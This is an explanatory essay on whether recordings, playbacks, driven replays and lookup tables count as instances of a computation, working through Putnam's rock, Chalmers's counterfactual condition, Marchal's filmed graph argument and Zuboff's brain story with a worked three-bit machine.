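# Recordings, replays and lookup tables as instances of a computation

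## What it means for a physical process to run a computation

A computation is a set of states together with a rule that fixes which state comes next. It is abstract, like a game of chess considered apart from any board, and many different physical systems can carry out the same one. Philosophers say that such a system *implements* the computation. Since the 1970s they have argued about what implementation requires, mostly using examples such as rocks, walls and buckets of water, which few people want to count as computers. Recordings raise the same problem.

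Suppose a machine runs a program once and saves its complete state after every step. The next day, a technician plays the saved states back on a panel with one lamp for each memory cell, so the same states occur again in the same order and at the same speed. The machine produced each state by applying the program's rule to the previous one, but in the replay each state occurs because it is next in the file. Is the replay a second run of the program, or only a record of the first?

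Philosophers who tie minds to computations need to decide whether playing back a recording of a computation counts as running it. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, discusses the thesis that implementing the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. If that thesis is true and a playback counts as a run, then playing back a recording of the right computation is enough for having a mind.

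The question also comes up for an agent that has to find itself in a physical world. For example, a program's world might contain a thousand machines, some executing its code and others replaying logs of what it did last week. Its current decision will show up in the machines executing its code but won't change the logs, so it needs to know which of these processes are itself. Mallah points out in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that if computations give rise to observers, what an observer should expect to see depends not only on which computations occur but also on the number, or amount, of instances of each. An *instance* is a particular physical occurrence that counts as a run.

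*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) holds that consciousness requires more than a formal mapping from physical states to computational ones, even if a theory of computation does not. Someone who accepts that the playback is a second run can therefore still deny that it involves any experience.

### A machine with three bits

A very small computation is enough to make these ideas exact. Its state consists of three bits, x, y and z. At each step the new x is y XOR z (1 if exactly one of the two is 1), the new y is the old x, and the new z is x AND y (1 only if both are 1). All three bits change together. There are eight possible states, and the rule covers each of them:

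| State (xyz) | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 000 |
| 100 | 010 |
| 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 011 |

If the machine starts at 110, the new x is 1 XOR 0, which is 1. The new y copies the old x, which is also 1, and the new z is 1 AND 1, which is 1. So the next state is 111. From there, the new x is 1 XOR 1, which is 0, while y and z are both 1, giving 011. The next step gives 000, and the machine stays there.

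A *run* is one pass of a physical system through the states of a computation from a given start, and the *trace* is the list of states it visits. Here the trace is 110, 111, 011, 000. A *recording* is a stored trace, and a *playback* shows the stored states in order, with the recording rather than the previous state determining each one. Mallah's definition of a run also requires the system to be implementing the computation as it passes through the states. The dispute over playback is about whether it meets this requirement.

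If someone flips the middle bit after the first step, the machine's state changes from 111 to 101. The machine then applies its rule to 101 and goes to 110. If someone makes the same change to the playback, by switching off the middle lamp while the second state is showing, the next state on the panel is still 011.

The trace also leaves most of the rule undetermined. It shows what follows 110, 111 and 011, but not what follows the other five states, each of which could lead to any of the eight. So 8 to the fifth power, or 32,768, different rules produce this trace from this starting state, and a recording of one of these computations is also, state for state, a recording of all the others.

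### Putnam's rock

On the simplest account of implementation, a physical system runs a computation during some period if there is a mapping from its physical states to the computation's formal states such that, whenever the system passes from one physical state to another, the computation's rule leads from the first corresponding formal state to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account and traces it to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. In 1988 Putnam published a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule, such as the three-bit machine. Putnam used the proof to argue against computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the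 right computational organisation. If a rock has every such organisation, he argued, that view cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) restates the proof using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity act on the rock from outside, so its total physical state, specified in perfect detail, is never the same twice. We can divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s1 to s7, and choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We then define *a* as the condition of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and *b* as the condition of being in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *abababa*. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock has run the automaton.

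The construction does not depend on the alternating pattern. If we map the rock's first four stages to 110, 111, 011 and 000, then it has run the three-bit machine, although no XOR took place in it.

Putnam's argument was the first rigorous version of an older worry. Ian Hinckfuss had suggested that the molecules in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly go through the steps of a human mind's program, and John Searle later said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If such claims are true, saying that a system implements a computation doesn't distinguish it from any other system. Shagrir notes that computer scientists work hard to find faster algorithms for problems such as factoring, yet a rock would already be running both the slow and the fast algorithms.

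### The counterfactual condition

Chalmers attributes the problem to the kind of conditional in the criterion. The statement "whenever the system is in this state, it passes to that one" can be true by coincidence if it only describes what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. Implementation requires the stronger claim that the system *would* pass to the second state however it came to be in the first.

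The rock fails the stronger reading for two reasons. First, the transitions it went through were not reliable, since a slightly different breeze could have pushed it into a state outside the mapping. Second, the mapping covers only the states that came up. If a rock has "run" the three-bit machine from 110, nothing in it corresponds to 101, so nothing in it would have gone from 101 to 110. Chalmers concludes that Putnam matched the rock to a trace of one run, not to the automaton itself.

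The *counterfactual condition* requires that the system would also have followed the rule from states it did not enter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a device that goes from 3 and 3 to 9 on one occasion. This is not enough to make it a multiplier, because a multiplier would also have given the correct products for other inputs. Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened rest on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that the condition does not need this notion. It requires the transition to be lawful in all or at least most circumstances, as gravity is, unlike a pull that happened only between 12:00 and 12:07.

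Most accounts of implementation now include some version of this condition. It implies that whether a system ran a computation can depend on parts that did nothing during the run, which Tim Maudlin found absurd in a well-known 1989 argument. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, argues from a weaker claim than Putnam's full conclusion, namely that an open system can match an automaton's trace for a limited time. But dropping the condition creates a serious problem because, as Mallah observes, any row of inert bits can then count as the output of any calculation on bits.

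The condition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Chalmers himself shows how, with a device that has two parts. One is a clock, which moves reliably through a series of readings that never repeat. The other is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For the three-bit machine the following mapping will do:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | 110 | 111 | 011 | 000 | 000 |
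| Dial 2 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 011 | 000 |
| Dial 3 | 001 | 100 | 010 | 100 | 010 |

The dial is in fact at 1, so the device goes through the expected trace. But all eight states now have physical counterparts, and the clock's ticking leads from each one to the right successor. If the device had been in the condition that stands for 101 (dial at 2, clock at 1), it would have gone to a condition that stands for 110. With a clock whose readings go on forever, the table can be extended to the right indefinitely. Every conditional is true, but the device only ticks, and whoever wrote the table did the computing.

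### Separate parts for separate bits

Chalmers took this to show that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. Adding inputs helps only a little. A device with a dial and a memory of every input implements every automaton that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, because a mapping can always pick out the right formal state from the stored inputs. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs zero whatever the input. With a dial and an input memory, it implements a program that tests whether a number is prime and then prints zero regardless of the result.

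These devices lack internal structure. The formal states were single labels, and a mapping can attach a label to anything. Chalmers therefore defined a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, each with its own value and its own rule for updating it. To implement one, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and the regions must change as the rules specify for every combination of their states.

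On this account, the three-bit machine needs separate places for x, y and z. Three transistor circuits can provide them, and so can three buckets and a person following written instructions. The clock and dial cannot, because each bit can be found only by reading both together. No part holds y alone, so changing y while keeping x and z the same can require adjusting both. For example, going from 111 to 101 with the dial at 1 means setting the clock back one reading and turning the dial to 2.

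The requirement may be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, the same variable can be stored in different places at different times, and Chalmers grants that a looser kind of independence might be enough. But the components must have some independence, or the list of them is equivalent to a single label.

### What still slips through

Chalmers found a counterexample to this account as well. In it, three regions each hold a string of symbols, and at every step each region copies the strings of all three. Every region then holds the full history, and a mapping can read the correct next bit from it for any combination of strings. The strings triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer than at the start. Chalmers took some comfort in the fact that no such system could match a brain's activity for even a fraction of a second.

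That reassurance does not extend to small computations. Over the three steps from 110 to 000, strings that begin with one symbol grow to 27, so the three regions together hold only 81 symbols. Mallah gives an example that needs no growth. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are placed in separate spots on a scale, and each spot stands for a binary digit. Every combination of weights moves the pointer to a different position, so a mapping can label each position "prime" or "not prime" and always be right. The digits have separate regions and the counterfactuals hold, so the scale would count as testing numbers for primality.

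Under Mallah's remedy, the physical state behind a bit must not reveal the other current bits. It also must not reveal the earlier values that produced the bit, beyond what the bit's own value implies. In the three-bit machine, a z of 1 shows that x and y were both 1 a step earlier, which is allowed because it follows from the machine's rule. But if z is 0 and its physical state still shows which of x and y was 0, the mapping violates Mallah's restriction. The scale's pointer fails for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a related rule in 2024, that knowing the exact physical state should let someone infer exactly as much about the course of the computation as knowing the formal state does.

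Research on artificial neural networks has run into the same difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation through interventions. Roughly, a system implements a computation if, under some permitted translation between them, changing part of the system has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the computation. The definition therefore depends on which translations are permitted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly weak assumptions that any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation. They also tested language models with random, untrained weights, using a task that asks which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task, but their match with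 an algorithm for it under interventions reached 100 per cent.

Allowing only linear translations would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but some networks appear to store information nonlinearly. In the same experiments, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so simplicity does seem to reflect something real about the network. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep the liberal definition but to say that a mapping explains a system only if it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs. This works for understanding a network, but it is awkward for counting instances, because under the liberal definition one network would contain an instance of every algorithm the theorem covers.

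### Where a playback stands

Most of these repairs restrict which mappings are allowed, but a playback needs no unusual mapping. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) distinguish systems such as cells and turbulent flows, for which a scientist must find or impose a mapping from physical states to logical ones, from built computers, whose engineers choose the mapping before the machine starts. The technician's panel uses the engineers' mapping. A lit lamp means 1, as a high voltage did in the original, and each bit has its own region of the panel. Jack Copeland's objection to Searle's wall, that someone tailored the mapping to the computation after the fact, therefore doesn't apply to the panel.

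The playback fails only in its transitions. The lamps showing 111 do not cause the lamps to show 011 next, and if someone changes them to 101, the panel still shows 011 next. Only the counterfactual condition rules out the playback as a run, so anyone who drops that condition needs another reason to say that the program ran only once. Chalmers applies the same reasoning to minds. A videotape of someone's life might show every state in the right order and still have no cognition, because a cognitive system must at least be able to work in more than one way. This is an additional claim about cognition, and we don't need it to conclude that the tape does not implement the computation, which already follows from the definition.

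## Recordings, playback and Marchal's filmed graph argument

"Replay" can refer to several different processes, and an argument can easily shift from one to another. The three-bit machine's run from 110 can illustrate the four worth distinguishing.

A *stored trace* is a recording that nothing reads. For example, someone writes the twelve bits 110 111 011 000 to a disk and puts the disk in a drawer. On the disk, 111 comes before 011 only in position, as page 1 of a book comes before page 2.

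A *playback* is what the technician's panel does with its lamps.

In a *driven replay*, the technician connects a controller to the three circuits that held x, y and z. At each step, the controller forces every circuit to its recorded value, so the same voltages occur in the same circuits as in the first run.

*Re-execution* needs the least storage. The technician saves only the starting state, 110, then resets the circuits to it and lets them run. If a program takes input, such as keystrokes, the technician also has to save the inputs and when they arrived. The technician doesn't have to save the later states, 111, 011 and 000, because the machine computes them again.

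A playback, a driven replay and a re-execution look the same to someone who watches only the three bits. The previous state determines each state in a re-execution, while the recording determines it in a playback or a driven replay.

### Changing one state

Changing the second state from 111 to 101 already told the machine and the panel apart. The same *intervention test* works on all four kinds of replay:

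| | Next state without the change | Next state after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored trace | 011 (next on the disk) | 011 (next on the disk) |
| Playback | 011 | 011 |
| Driven replay | 011 | 011 |
| Re-execution | 011 | 110 |

Only the re-execution goes where the rule leads from 101.

Testing a single change can mislead. Suppose someone switches off both lit lamps during the third state of the playback, turning 011 into 000. The panel shows 000 next, and the rule also leads from 000 to 000, so the playback appears to pass, but only because 011 and 000 have the same successor. A proper test therefore needs many changes, and for such a small machine it can include all of them. After any of the seven possible changes to the second state, the playback still shows 011, but the rule never does, because only 111 leads to 011.

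Changing the recording has a different effect. If someone edits the second entry to 101 before the playback starts, the panel shows 110, 101, 011, 000. So each state of the lamps depends on an entry in the file, not on another state of the lamps. The states are reliably correlated because they have a common cause. Similarly, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, but moving the barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm.

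The playback device runs a computation of its own, which follows the rule "show this entry, then go to the next". A counter keeps its place in the file, and if someone moves the counter forward by one, the panel skips a state and carries on from there. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, calls this kind of computation "utterly trivial", since it only reads states from a recording. The device runs the same computation whether the file came from the three-bit machine or from a simulation of a brain.

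### The same states in the same order

The main reason to count a playback as a run is that it seems to lack nothing that the original run had. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, describes a human mind and its surroundings simulated as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to a simple rule. The grid has no input or output. On the first pass, the computer calculates each new frame of the grid and saves it. On the second pass, it loads the saved frames into the same memory one by one. If loading a frame takes as long as calculating it did, the memory goes through the same states, in the same order, for the same lengths of time. The author tentatively concludes that the mind would be conscious on the second pass too.

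This claim is about consciousness, but someone could argue in the same way that the second pass is a run of the same computation. Either argument is hard to confine to this case. If only the states matter, it is unclear why they have to pass through working memory, since the disk already holds the same bits, or why they should all be on one disk. The essay's author goes on to imagine each frame on a separate drive, with the drives in different countries and then in different galaxies. The author no longer finds the conclusion intuitive once nothing reads the disk, but finds it hard to say why.

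If a run requires each state to depend on the one before, the break comes earlier, when the frames are loaded instead of calculated. Distance and delay don't remove this dependence by themselves. A computer in Lisbon could calculate 111 from 110 and send the result to Sydney, where another computer calculates 011 from that a year later. If someone altered the message on the way, the computer in Sydney would get a different result. Stored frames don't depend on each other in this way, whether they are on the scattered drives or next to each other on one disk.

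The author has a doubt about this answer. The rule of a cellular automaton can be very simple and look nothing like biology, so it seems odd that a mind should need the computer to apply it. But the rule connects the parts of the simulated brain. A change in a cell of the simulated eye reaches the simulated visual cortex only because the computer applies the rule over and over. The essay also suggests recording the state of every transistor during the calculation and replaying the recording. This would include all the intermediate states of the calculation, but the added detail would not make the recorded states depend on each other. If someone changed one transistor state during the replay, the next frame would be the same.

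Kory Heath judged a similar case the other way, in a reply to *MGA 2* (Marchal 2008), a post on an internet discussion group. In Heath's example, a program runs a universe with creatures in it in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The program stores the state of every cell at every tick and later copies the stored values back into the grid. Heath compared this playback to printing each moment on paper and flipping through the pages, and thought that someone who believes minds are computations could hardly attribute consciousness to it.

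Brent Meeker objected that cells in a Life program never act on their neighbours, because the processor does all the work. He asked why it should then matter whether the processor's gates or a huge table determines a cell's next state. It matters because in an ordinary run the processor reads a cell's neighbours before it sets the cell, whereas in Heath's playback it reads only the clock and would copy in the same value whatever states the neighbours were in.

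Another participant, Jason Resch, agreed with Heath but noticed that if a stored trace is not a run, it might seem that nothing is a run. Physicists often treat time as a fourth dimension, and on that picture the whole universe resembles a recording, with every state of every brain already laid out. But however we picture time, the laws of physics connect one state of a working machine to the next. Given the circuits and the state 111, the next state must be 011. The laws don't connect the entries on a disk in this way, since any three bits could be stored next to 111.

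### Code that nobody runs and code that runs three times

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a table, much larger than the observable universe, that lists a brain's response to every sequence of stimuli it could receive. If such a table could bring about someone's consciousness, he asks, does anyone have to consult it? Why couldn't it do so "just by sitting there doing nothing"?

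Aaronson is asking about consciousness and leaves the question open. It is easier to settle whether an unread table is running a computation. It isn't, because nothing in it happens after anything else, and changing one entry has no effect on the others. A program that nobody runs isn't a running computation either. A stored trace contains the states of a run but lacks the rule, while a stored program with its starting state has the rule but not the later states. Anyone could use the program to work out those states, but no run has taken place until someone does.

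Aaronson also asks whether a computer simulating a brain would produce three copies of the person's consciousness if it ran the code three times and took a majority vote of the outcomes, purely to guard against errors. There are three runs, because changing a state in one changes what follows in that run but not in the others. The count is less clear if the computer takes the vote after every step. If someone then changes one copy from 111 to 101, the other two outvote it and all three end up in 011. Someone has to change at least two copies to affect what comes next, so the three behave more like one machine with redundant parts.

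In another of Aaronson's cases, which he credits to Andy Drucker, the simulation runs under fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. To anyone without the key, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. But if the three-bit machine ran this way and someone replaced the encrypted 111 with an encrypted 101, an encrypted 110 would come next. Each state still depends on the one before it, although hardly anyone could detect this. In a playback, anyone can read the states, but they don't depend on each other.

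In Aaronson's last case, a computer simulates a brain and then reverses the simulation, as quantum computers do with calculations to clear away leftover data. He asks whether the simulated brain would have its experiences again on the way back, or whether there would be no experience at all, since the two passes together change nothing. On the backward pass, each state depends on the one before it by the inverse of the original rule, so the computer goes through the same states without running the same computation again. The three-bit machine couldn't run backwards without extra memory, because 001 and 010 both lead to 100.

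### The filmed graph

Bruno Marchal's argument about recordings is from 1988, a year before Maudlin's. He published it in French, as *l'argument du graphe filmé*, and retold it in English in 2008. The argument concerns consciousness and starts from two beliefs that people often hold together.

One of the two beliefs is mechanism, or computationalism. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, explains it as the faith of a patient who says yes to a doctor offering an artificial brain. The patient believes that, at some level of detail, the doctor could replace all the patient's parts with digital ones that do the same job, and the patient would notice no difference. The other belief is the *activity thesis*, that the experience during a period depends only on the physical activity in that period. Marchal calls this the physical supervenience thesis and argues that the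 two beliefs together lead to an absurdity.

Marchal (2008) opens this version of the argument by imagining a woman called Alice whose brain consists of artificial logic gates. During an exam one gate fails to send its signal, but a particle from a distant explosion happens to strike the next gate at the right moment, so that gate does what it would have done if the signal had arrived. More gates fail, and lucky particles also replace their signals. The question is whether Alice is still conscious. Russell Standish replied that it would matter whether the gates controlling her output had failed too.

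*MGA 2* replaces the exam with a dream, in which Alice has no output and almost no input, and the luck with a film. Her brain is a network of NOR gates, each of which gives 1 only when all its inputs are 0. Marchal spreads the gates out on a plane, uses laser beams for the wires, and puts the network between two sheets of glass. A liquid crystal fills the space around it. Whenever light falls on the line between two gates, the crystal sends a beam along that line in the right direction. Under mechanism, neither the position of the gates nor the use of electricity matters to the computation, so when the network runs from a certain saved state, Alice dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom.

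Marchal now films the network during the dream. Later, some of its gates break, and he projects the film back onto the glass at the right size and speed. Where a gate fails to send a beam, light from the film triggers the beam instead. Eventually all the gates are broken and the film supplies every signal. The activity thesis allows this step because the same beams cross the same glass at the same times. Marchal adds a principle, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a neuron or gate has no intelligence of its own and so can't distinguish another gate's signal from a projector's.

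The remaining steps remove parts. Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, relies on the premise that if a system doesn't use a part over some range of activity, removing that part doesn't change what the system does in that range. For example, someone who only ever uses 990 of a computer's thousand processors can remove the other ten.

Standish gives the shortest version of the rest of the argument. The glass plate no longer has any effect on anything, so Marchal can take it away. The light shining through the film then has no effect either, so he can switch off the lamp. That leaves a film running through a dark projector. But motion is relative, so a film moving past an observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a film at rest. Whether Alice is dreaming would then depend on whether somebody happened to be moving relative to the film.

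Marchal uses a thought experiment about a railway to arrive at a motionless film. On an imaginary planet, the frames of the film stand beside the track, each with its own lamp, and passengers see a movie as their train goes by. Alice doesn't need an audience in order to dream, so the train can be empty. An empty train contributes nothing to her dream, so it doesn't have to run, and without it the lamps have no purpose. Her dream would then depend on something completely inert.

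Marchal keeps mechanism and gives up the activity thesis. On his view, a pain that someone feels at a certain place and time belongs to a type of computation, not to the state of a machine at that place and time. Types of computation exist in the way that numbers do. In *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal 2023) he writes that he is no longer satisfied with his presentation of the argument and that Maudlin's is in some respects better.

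### Where the dependence stops

The steps are easier to check on the three-bit machine. Suppose the technician cuts the link that feeds z and lets the film supply z, while x and y still follow their rules. The run from 110 comes out as before. But if someone changes the second state from 111 to 101, the new x is 0 XOR 1, which is 1, the new y is 1, and the film sets z to 1. The next state is therefore 111, whereas the recording has 011 and the original rules give 110. So x and y have responded correctly to the change, but z has kept its recorded value.

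If the film supplies y as well, x still depends on the previous y and z, but nothing depends on x, so a change can affect at most the next step. Once the film supplies all three bits, changing one state has no effect on the next, although all the parts are still in place and the beams look the same. Anyone who thinks a run requires dependence between states can say the run ended here, before Marchal removed anything.

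The argument relies on the activity thesis at this step, but "activity" can mean two things. Standish describes the network with the film as physically identical to the original "at the state level". If activity is only a sequence of states, it is unchanged and the dream must continue. But activity may also include what causes each state, and that has changed, because the beams that used to come from gates now come from a projector. Someone who holds the activity thesis in this second sense can deny that Alice is still dreaming.

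Mechanism doesn't settle the matter either. The doctor offered parts that do the same job as the originals, and a film that makes z 1 regardless of x and y doesn't do the job of an AND gate. *The MGA revisited*, a later discussion on the same list, mentions a milder substitution, in which an OR gate replaces an AND gate whose two inputs are both 1. In the three-bit machine, this makes no difference to the first two steps from 110. At the third step x is 0 and y is 1, so the OR gate gives 1, and the machine goes to 001 instead of 000. With the OR gate, z still depends on x and y, though by the wrong rule, whereas under the film it doesn't depend on them at all. Standish points out that the idea that experience depends on computation doesn't settle such cases. It implies that two programs have the same experience if they would behave alike in all circumstances, but not that they do if they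 merely pass through the same states once.

Dennett's principle is right that a gate has no information about where its signal came from. But this is also true in the original network, so it is no evidence that the two networks are running the same computation.

Removing the plate raises a separate problem. Heath asked Marchal whether the light from the film was really triggering the gates, or whether he could just as well project it somewhere else. If the light triggers beams in the crystal, removing the plate also removes the beams, which are the activity the dream is supposed to depend on. The plate is then unlike the ten spare processors, which had never done anything. If the light triggers nothing, the activity had already stopped before the plate was removed. Switching off the lamp raises the same difficulty, because even if Alice needs no audience, that justifies removing only the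 audience and not the light.

Marchal also argues for these steps by supposing that someone cuts a hole in the screen on which the film appears. What goes into and comes out of that region is the same as before, he says, so the hole works as well as the missing piece of screen. He enlarges the hole until the screen is gone, then does the same to the film. Cutting a hole is like deleting the second entry from the recording that drives the technician's panel. The lamps go dark for one step and then show 011 and 000 on time, because nothing later depended on 111. In a re-execution, the same change would affect later steps. If someone set the bits to 000 at the second step, the machine would stay at 000 and never reach 011.

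So a hole does no damage to the rest of a playback for the same reason that a playback fails the intervention test. Marchal accepts this, and sums up his argument by saying that the movie "lacks causality between its parts". For him the film describes a computation but doesn't physically perform one, so he too denies that a playback is another instance. He only warns against basing this conclusion on what the film would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin's Olympia, a machine surrounded by idle parts, shows how such parts could make conditionals about other circumstances true without changing anything that happens.

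The last step, from a moving film to a still one, is the least secure. In a projector, the film moves past the lamp whether or not anyone is watching, so its motion does not depend only on the observer's point of view. The railway version avoids this problem by giving every frame its own lamp, but then all the frames are lit together and no longer follow one another in time. Abram Demski replied that the frames would have at most a "time-like" relation, and could not find a satisfactory account of that relation. When Demski brought in relativity, which has no single universal clock, Marchal granted that the railway version had a small weakness.

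### The earlier run

During filming, the frames did depend on one another. The camera recorded each pattern of beams because the gates had just produced it from the previous one, so interfering with the gates would have changed the later frames. Standish thinks the argument appears to break down here, because if Alice's dream had been different, the film would have been too, and to that extent the film is not independent of the dream. Standish answers that the experience belongs only to the original process, and that showing the film does not create one at the time and place of the showing.

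Meeker drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Marchal asked whether consciousness arises from the projection of the movie. Meeker thought it does, because the movie had copied a pattern that came from Alice's life, but quibbled with the word "arise".

The film's history can't be used to defend the activity thesis. Suppose random scratches on a blank film happen to match the real film exactly. Both films trigger the same beams when projected onto the glass. If only the real film gives Alice a dream, then something other than the present activity makes the difference, and the thesis is false. If both do, the earlier run was irrelevant. The history also doesn't turn a playback into a run, just as photocopying a worked sum isn't doing the arithmetic, even though the copy has the right answer because somebody once did it.

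Three ways remain to avoid the absurd conclusion. Marchal drops the idea that physical activity determines experience. This is drastic, since he goes on to argue that physics itself must be derivable from computations. It also gives physical copies a strange role. Marchal says that the film is still useful to Alice if her brain breaks down completely, because someone could rebuild her from it. But he says that showing the film slightly reduces her chances of being rebuilt, because the projector scratches it.

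Someone could instead reject computationalism, the idea that experience depends on computation. Marchal says Maudlin did this because he took materialism for granted. According to Standish, unless there are many worlds, anyone who rejects computationalism must accept that a copy of a conscious program might not be conscious.

The third response is to deny that the film preserved the run. Defenders of this response can keep both mechanism and a physical basis for experience if they count the causal links between the gates as part of the physical activity. They then have to say which links matter, and whether a link still counts if nothing ever happens along it. But the difference they rely on is physical and present during the dream. Blocking a single beam in the original network can change the beams after it, whereas blocking one under the projector leaves the later beams arriving on time.

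## Replaying recorded activity in the original parts

A driven replay forces the original parts through their recorded states. It resembles the first run more closely than a panel of lamps or a film does, because both the material and its activity are the same. If the parts are the neurons of a living brain, even someone who believes that only biological tissue can have experiences has no easy reason to dismiss the replay.

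### Zuboff's cartridges

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff described such a replay in a work of fiction, *The Story of a Brain* (1981). A disease is destroying a young man's body but not his nervous system, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a bath of nutrients and use electrodes to give it pleasant patterns of neural firing. They all believe his experience depends on the pattern of activity in his brain. One night a drunk watchman puts an arm in the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

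The friends consider joining the hemispheres by wire, then by radio. Either would carry each impulse to the neuron it used to reach, but slightly late, and the delay would garble the overall pattern. So one of them proposes fitting an "impulse cartridge" to the cut face of each hemisphere. The cartridge plays the impulses that would have come from the other side, at exactly the right moments. Because nothing now has to travel between the hemispheres, the friends can keep them in laboratories across town from each other, and can even run one half of a pattern one day and the other half the next.

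A colleague called Cassander objects at each stage that the friends have dropped a condition of normal experience that might be essential. They first drop the condition that the halves are close together, then that activity in one causes activity in the other, then that both are active at the same time. The others reply that a neuron responds the same way wherever its impulses come from, which is the principle that Marchal later took from Dennett.

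Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant, and billions of people across the galaxy take part. Then an attendant called Spoilar realises that if neither position nor causal connection matters, one neuron of each type could replace all the others of that type. If timing doesn't matter either, each would need to fire only once, and the neurons in anybody's head already do that. Every possible experience would then occur without the project. Spoilar's own beliefs about brains might be part of such an experience, so he would have no reason to trust the physiology his argument started from.

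Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, answered that the story causes trouble only for a crude notion of a pattern of activity. In a normal brain, if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired either, because A's impulse sets B off. With cartridges, B fires whether or not A does, so the neurons no longer run the same program. He added that a pattern depends on the roles of the neurons. If someone swapped two neurons in your brain, the brain would repeat an earlier pattern only if each neuron fired when the other used to. A neuron fired by a cartridge has no such role. Maudlin went on to argue, using his imagined machine Olympia, that running the right program isn't enough for experience either, but he thought Zuboff's story, if anything, helped the computationalists.

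On this answer, the problem comes from the cartridges rather than the distance between the hemispheres. Wires and radio slow the links between the hemispheres but preserve them. The first pair of cartridges cuts only those links, so the neurons within each hemisphere still trigger one another. We can do the same to the three-bit machine by putting x and y on one bench and z on another, with a cartridge on each bench to supply the recorded values from the other. Starting from 110, the machine still goes through the same states as before. But suppose someone switches off x in the second state, turning 111 into 011. On the first bench, the new x is 1 XOR 1, which is 0, and the new y is also 0. On the second bench, the cartridge still supplies 1 for both x and y, so the new z is 1. The result is 001, whereas the rule leads from 011 to 000.

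Each bench has applied its part of the rule correctly, but some of its inputs were recorded. Two smaller computations run side by side in place of the original. If every bit has its own bench and cartridge, no bit responds to any other, as with Zuboff's scattered neurons.

### Recording a whole brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum revisited Zuboff's story using imagined, more advanced versions of neuroscientists' existing tools. They start from the hypothesis that neurons firing causes consciousness, and ask the reader to keep or reject it at each of three steps.

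In the first step, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential, the brief voltage spike a neuron uses to signal, from every neuron in her brain. This is far beyond current technology. The largest electrode array they mention had 65,536 channels, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

In Step 1, a voltage clamp on each neuron plays the recording back. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that injects whatever current it takes to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage, and here it overrides every other influence on the neuron. During the recording, one neuron fired and made a second one fire. During the replay, both fire at the same times as in the recording, but each neuron's clamp makes it fire. The first neuron's spike still travels along its axon, but it doesn't affect when the second neuron fires. The neurons that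 move the participant's finger fire too, so she presses the button.

In Step 2, the experimenters use light-sensitive receptors to block every synapse in the brain. The firing doesn't change, because the clamps already control it. In Step 3, a surgeon cuts out the visual cortex, keeps it alive and eventually moves it away from the rest of the brain, while the replay continues in both. Further cuts like this eventually leave single neurons scattered around the world.

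Wherever someone thinks the experience of green stops, the answer has a price:

| The experience ends when | What this implies |
|---|---|
| the clamps take over | The same firing can occur with or without the experience, so firing is not the whole cause |
| light blocks the synapses | Something at the synapses matters, although it no longer affects any neuron's firing |
| the surgeon cuts | A scalpel makes a difference that blocking every synapse did not |
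| the surgeon moves the tissue away | Distance matters, and perhaps the size of a brain does too |
| never | Scattered neurons can share an experience |

Gidon and colleagues think that several well-known theories give no reason to stop attributing consciousness at any step. Francis Crick and Christof Koch attributed consciousness to the firing of particular neurons, and those neurons fire throughout. Victor Lamme's theory requires feedback between areas of the cortex, but if feedback matters only because it makes neurons fire, the replay supplies the firing. Global workspace theory, on which a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, seems to allow a replayed broadcast. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field stop attributing consciousness at Step 3, because moving the tissue changes the field. Integrated information theory stops at Step 1, because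 it measures consciousness by how the parts of a system can affect one another, and the clamps prevent the neurons from affecting one another's firing. Gidon and colleagues admit that their own theory, which concerns how certain neurons combine signals in their dendrites, doesn't settle the question.

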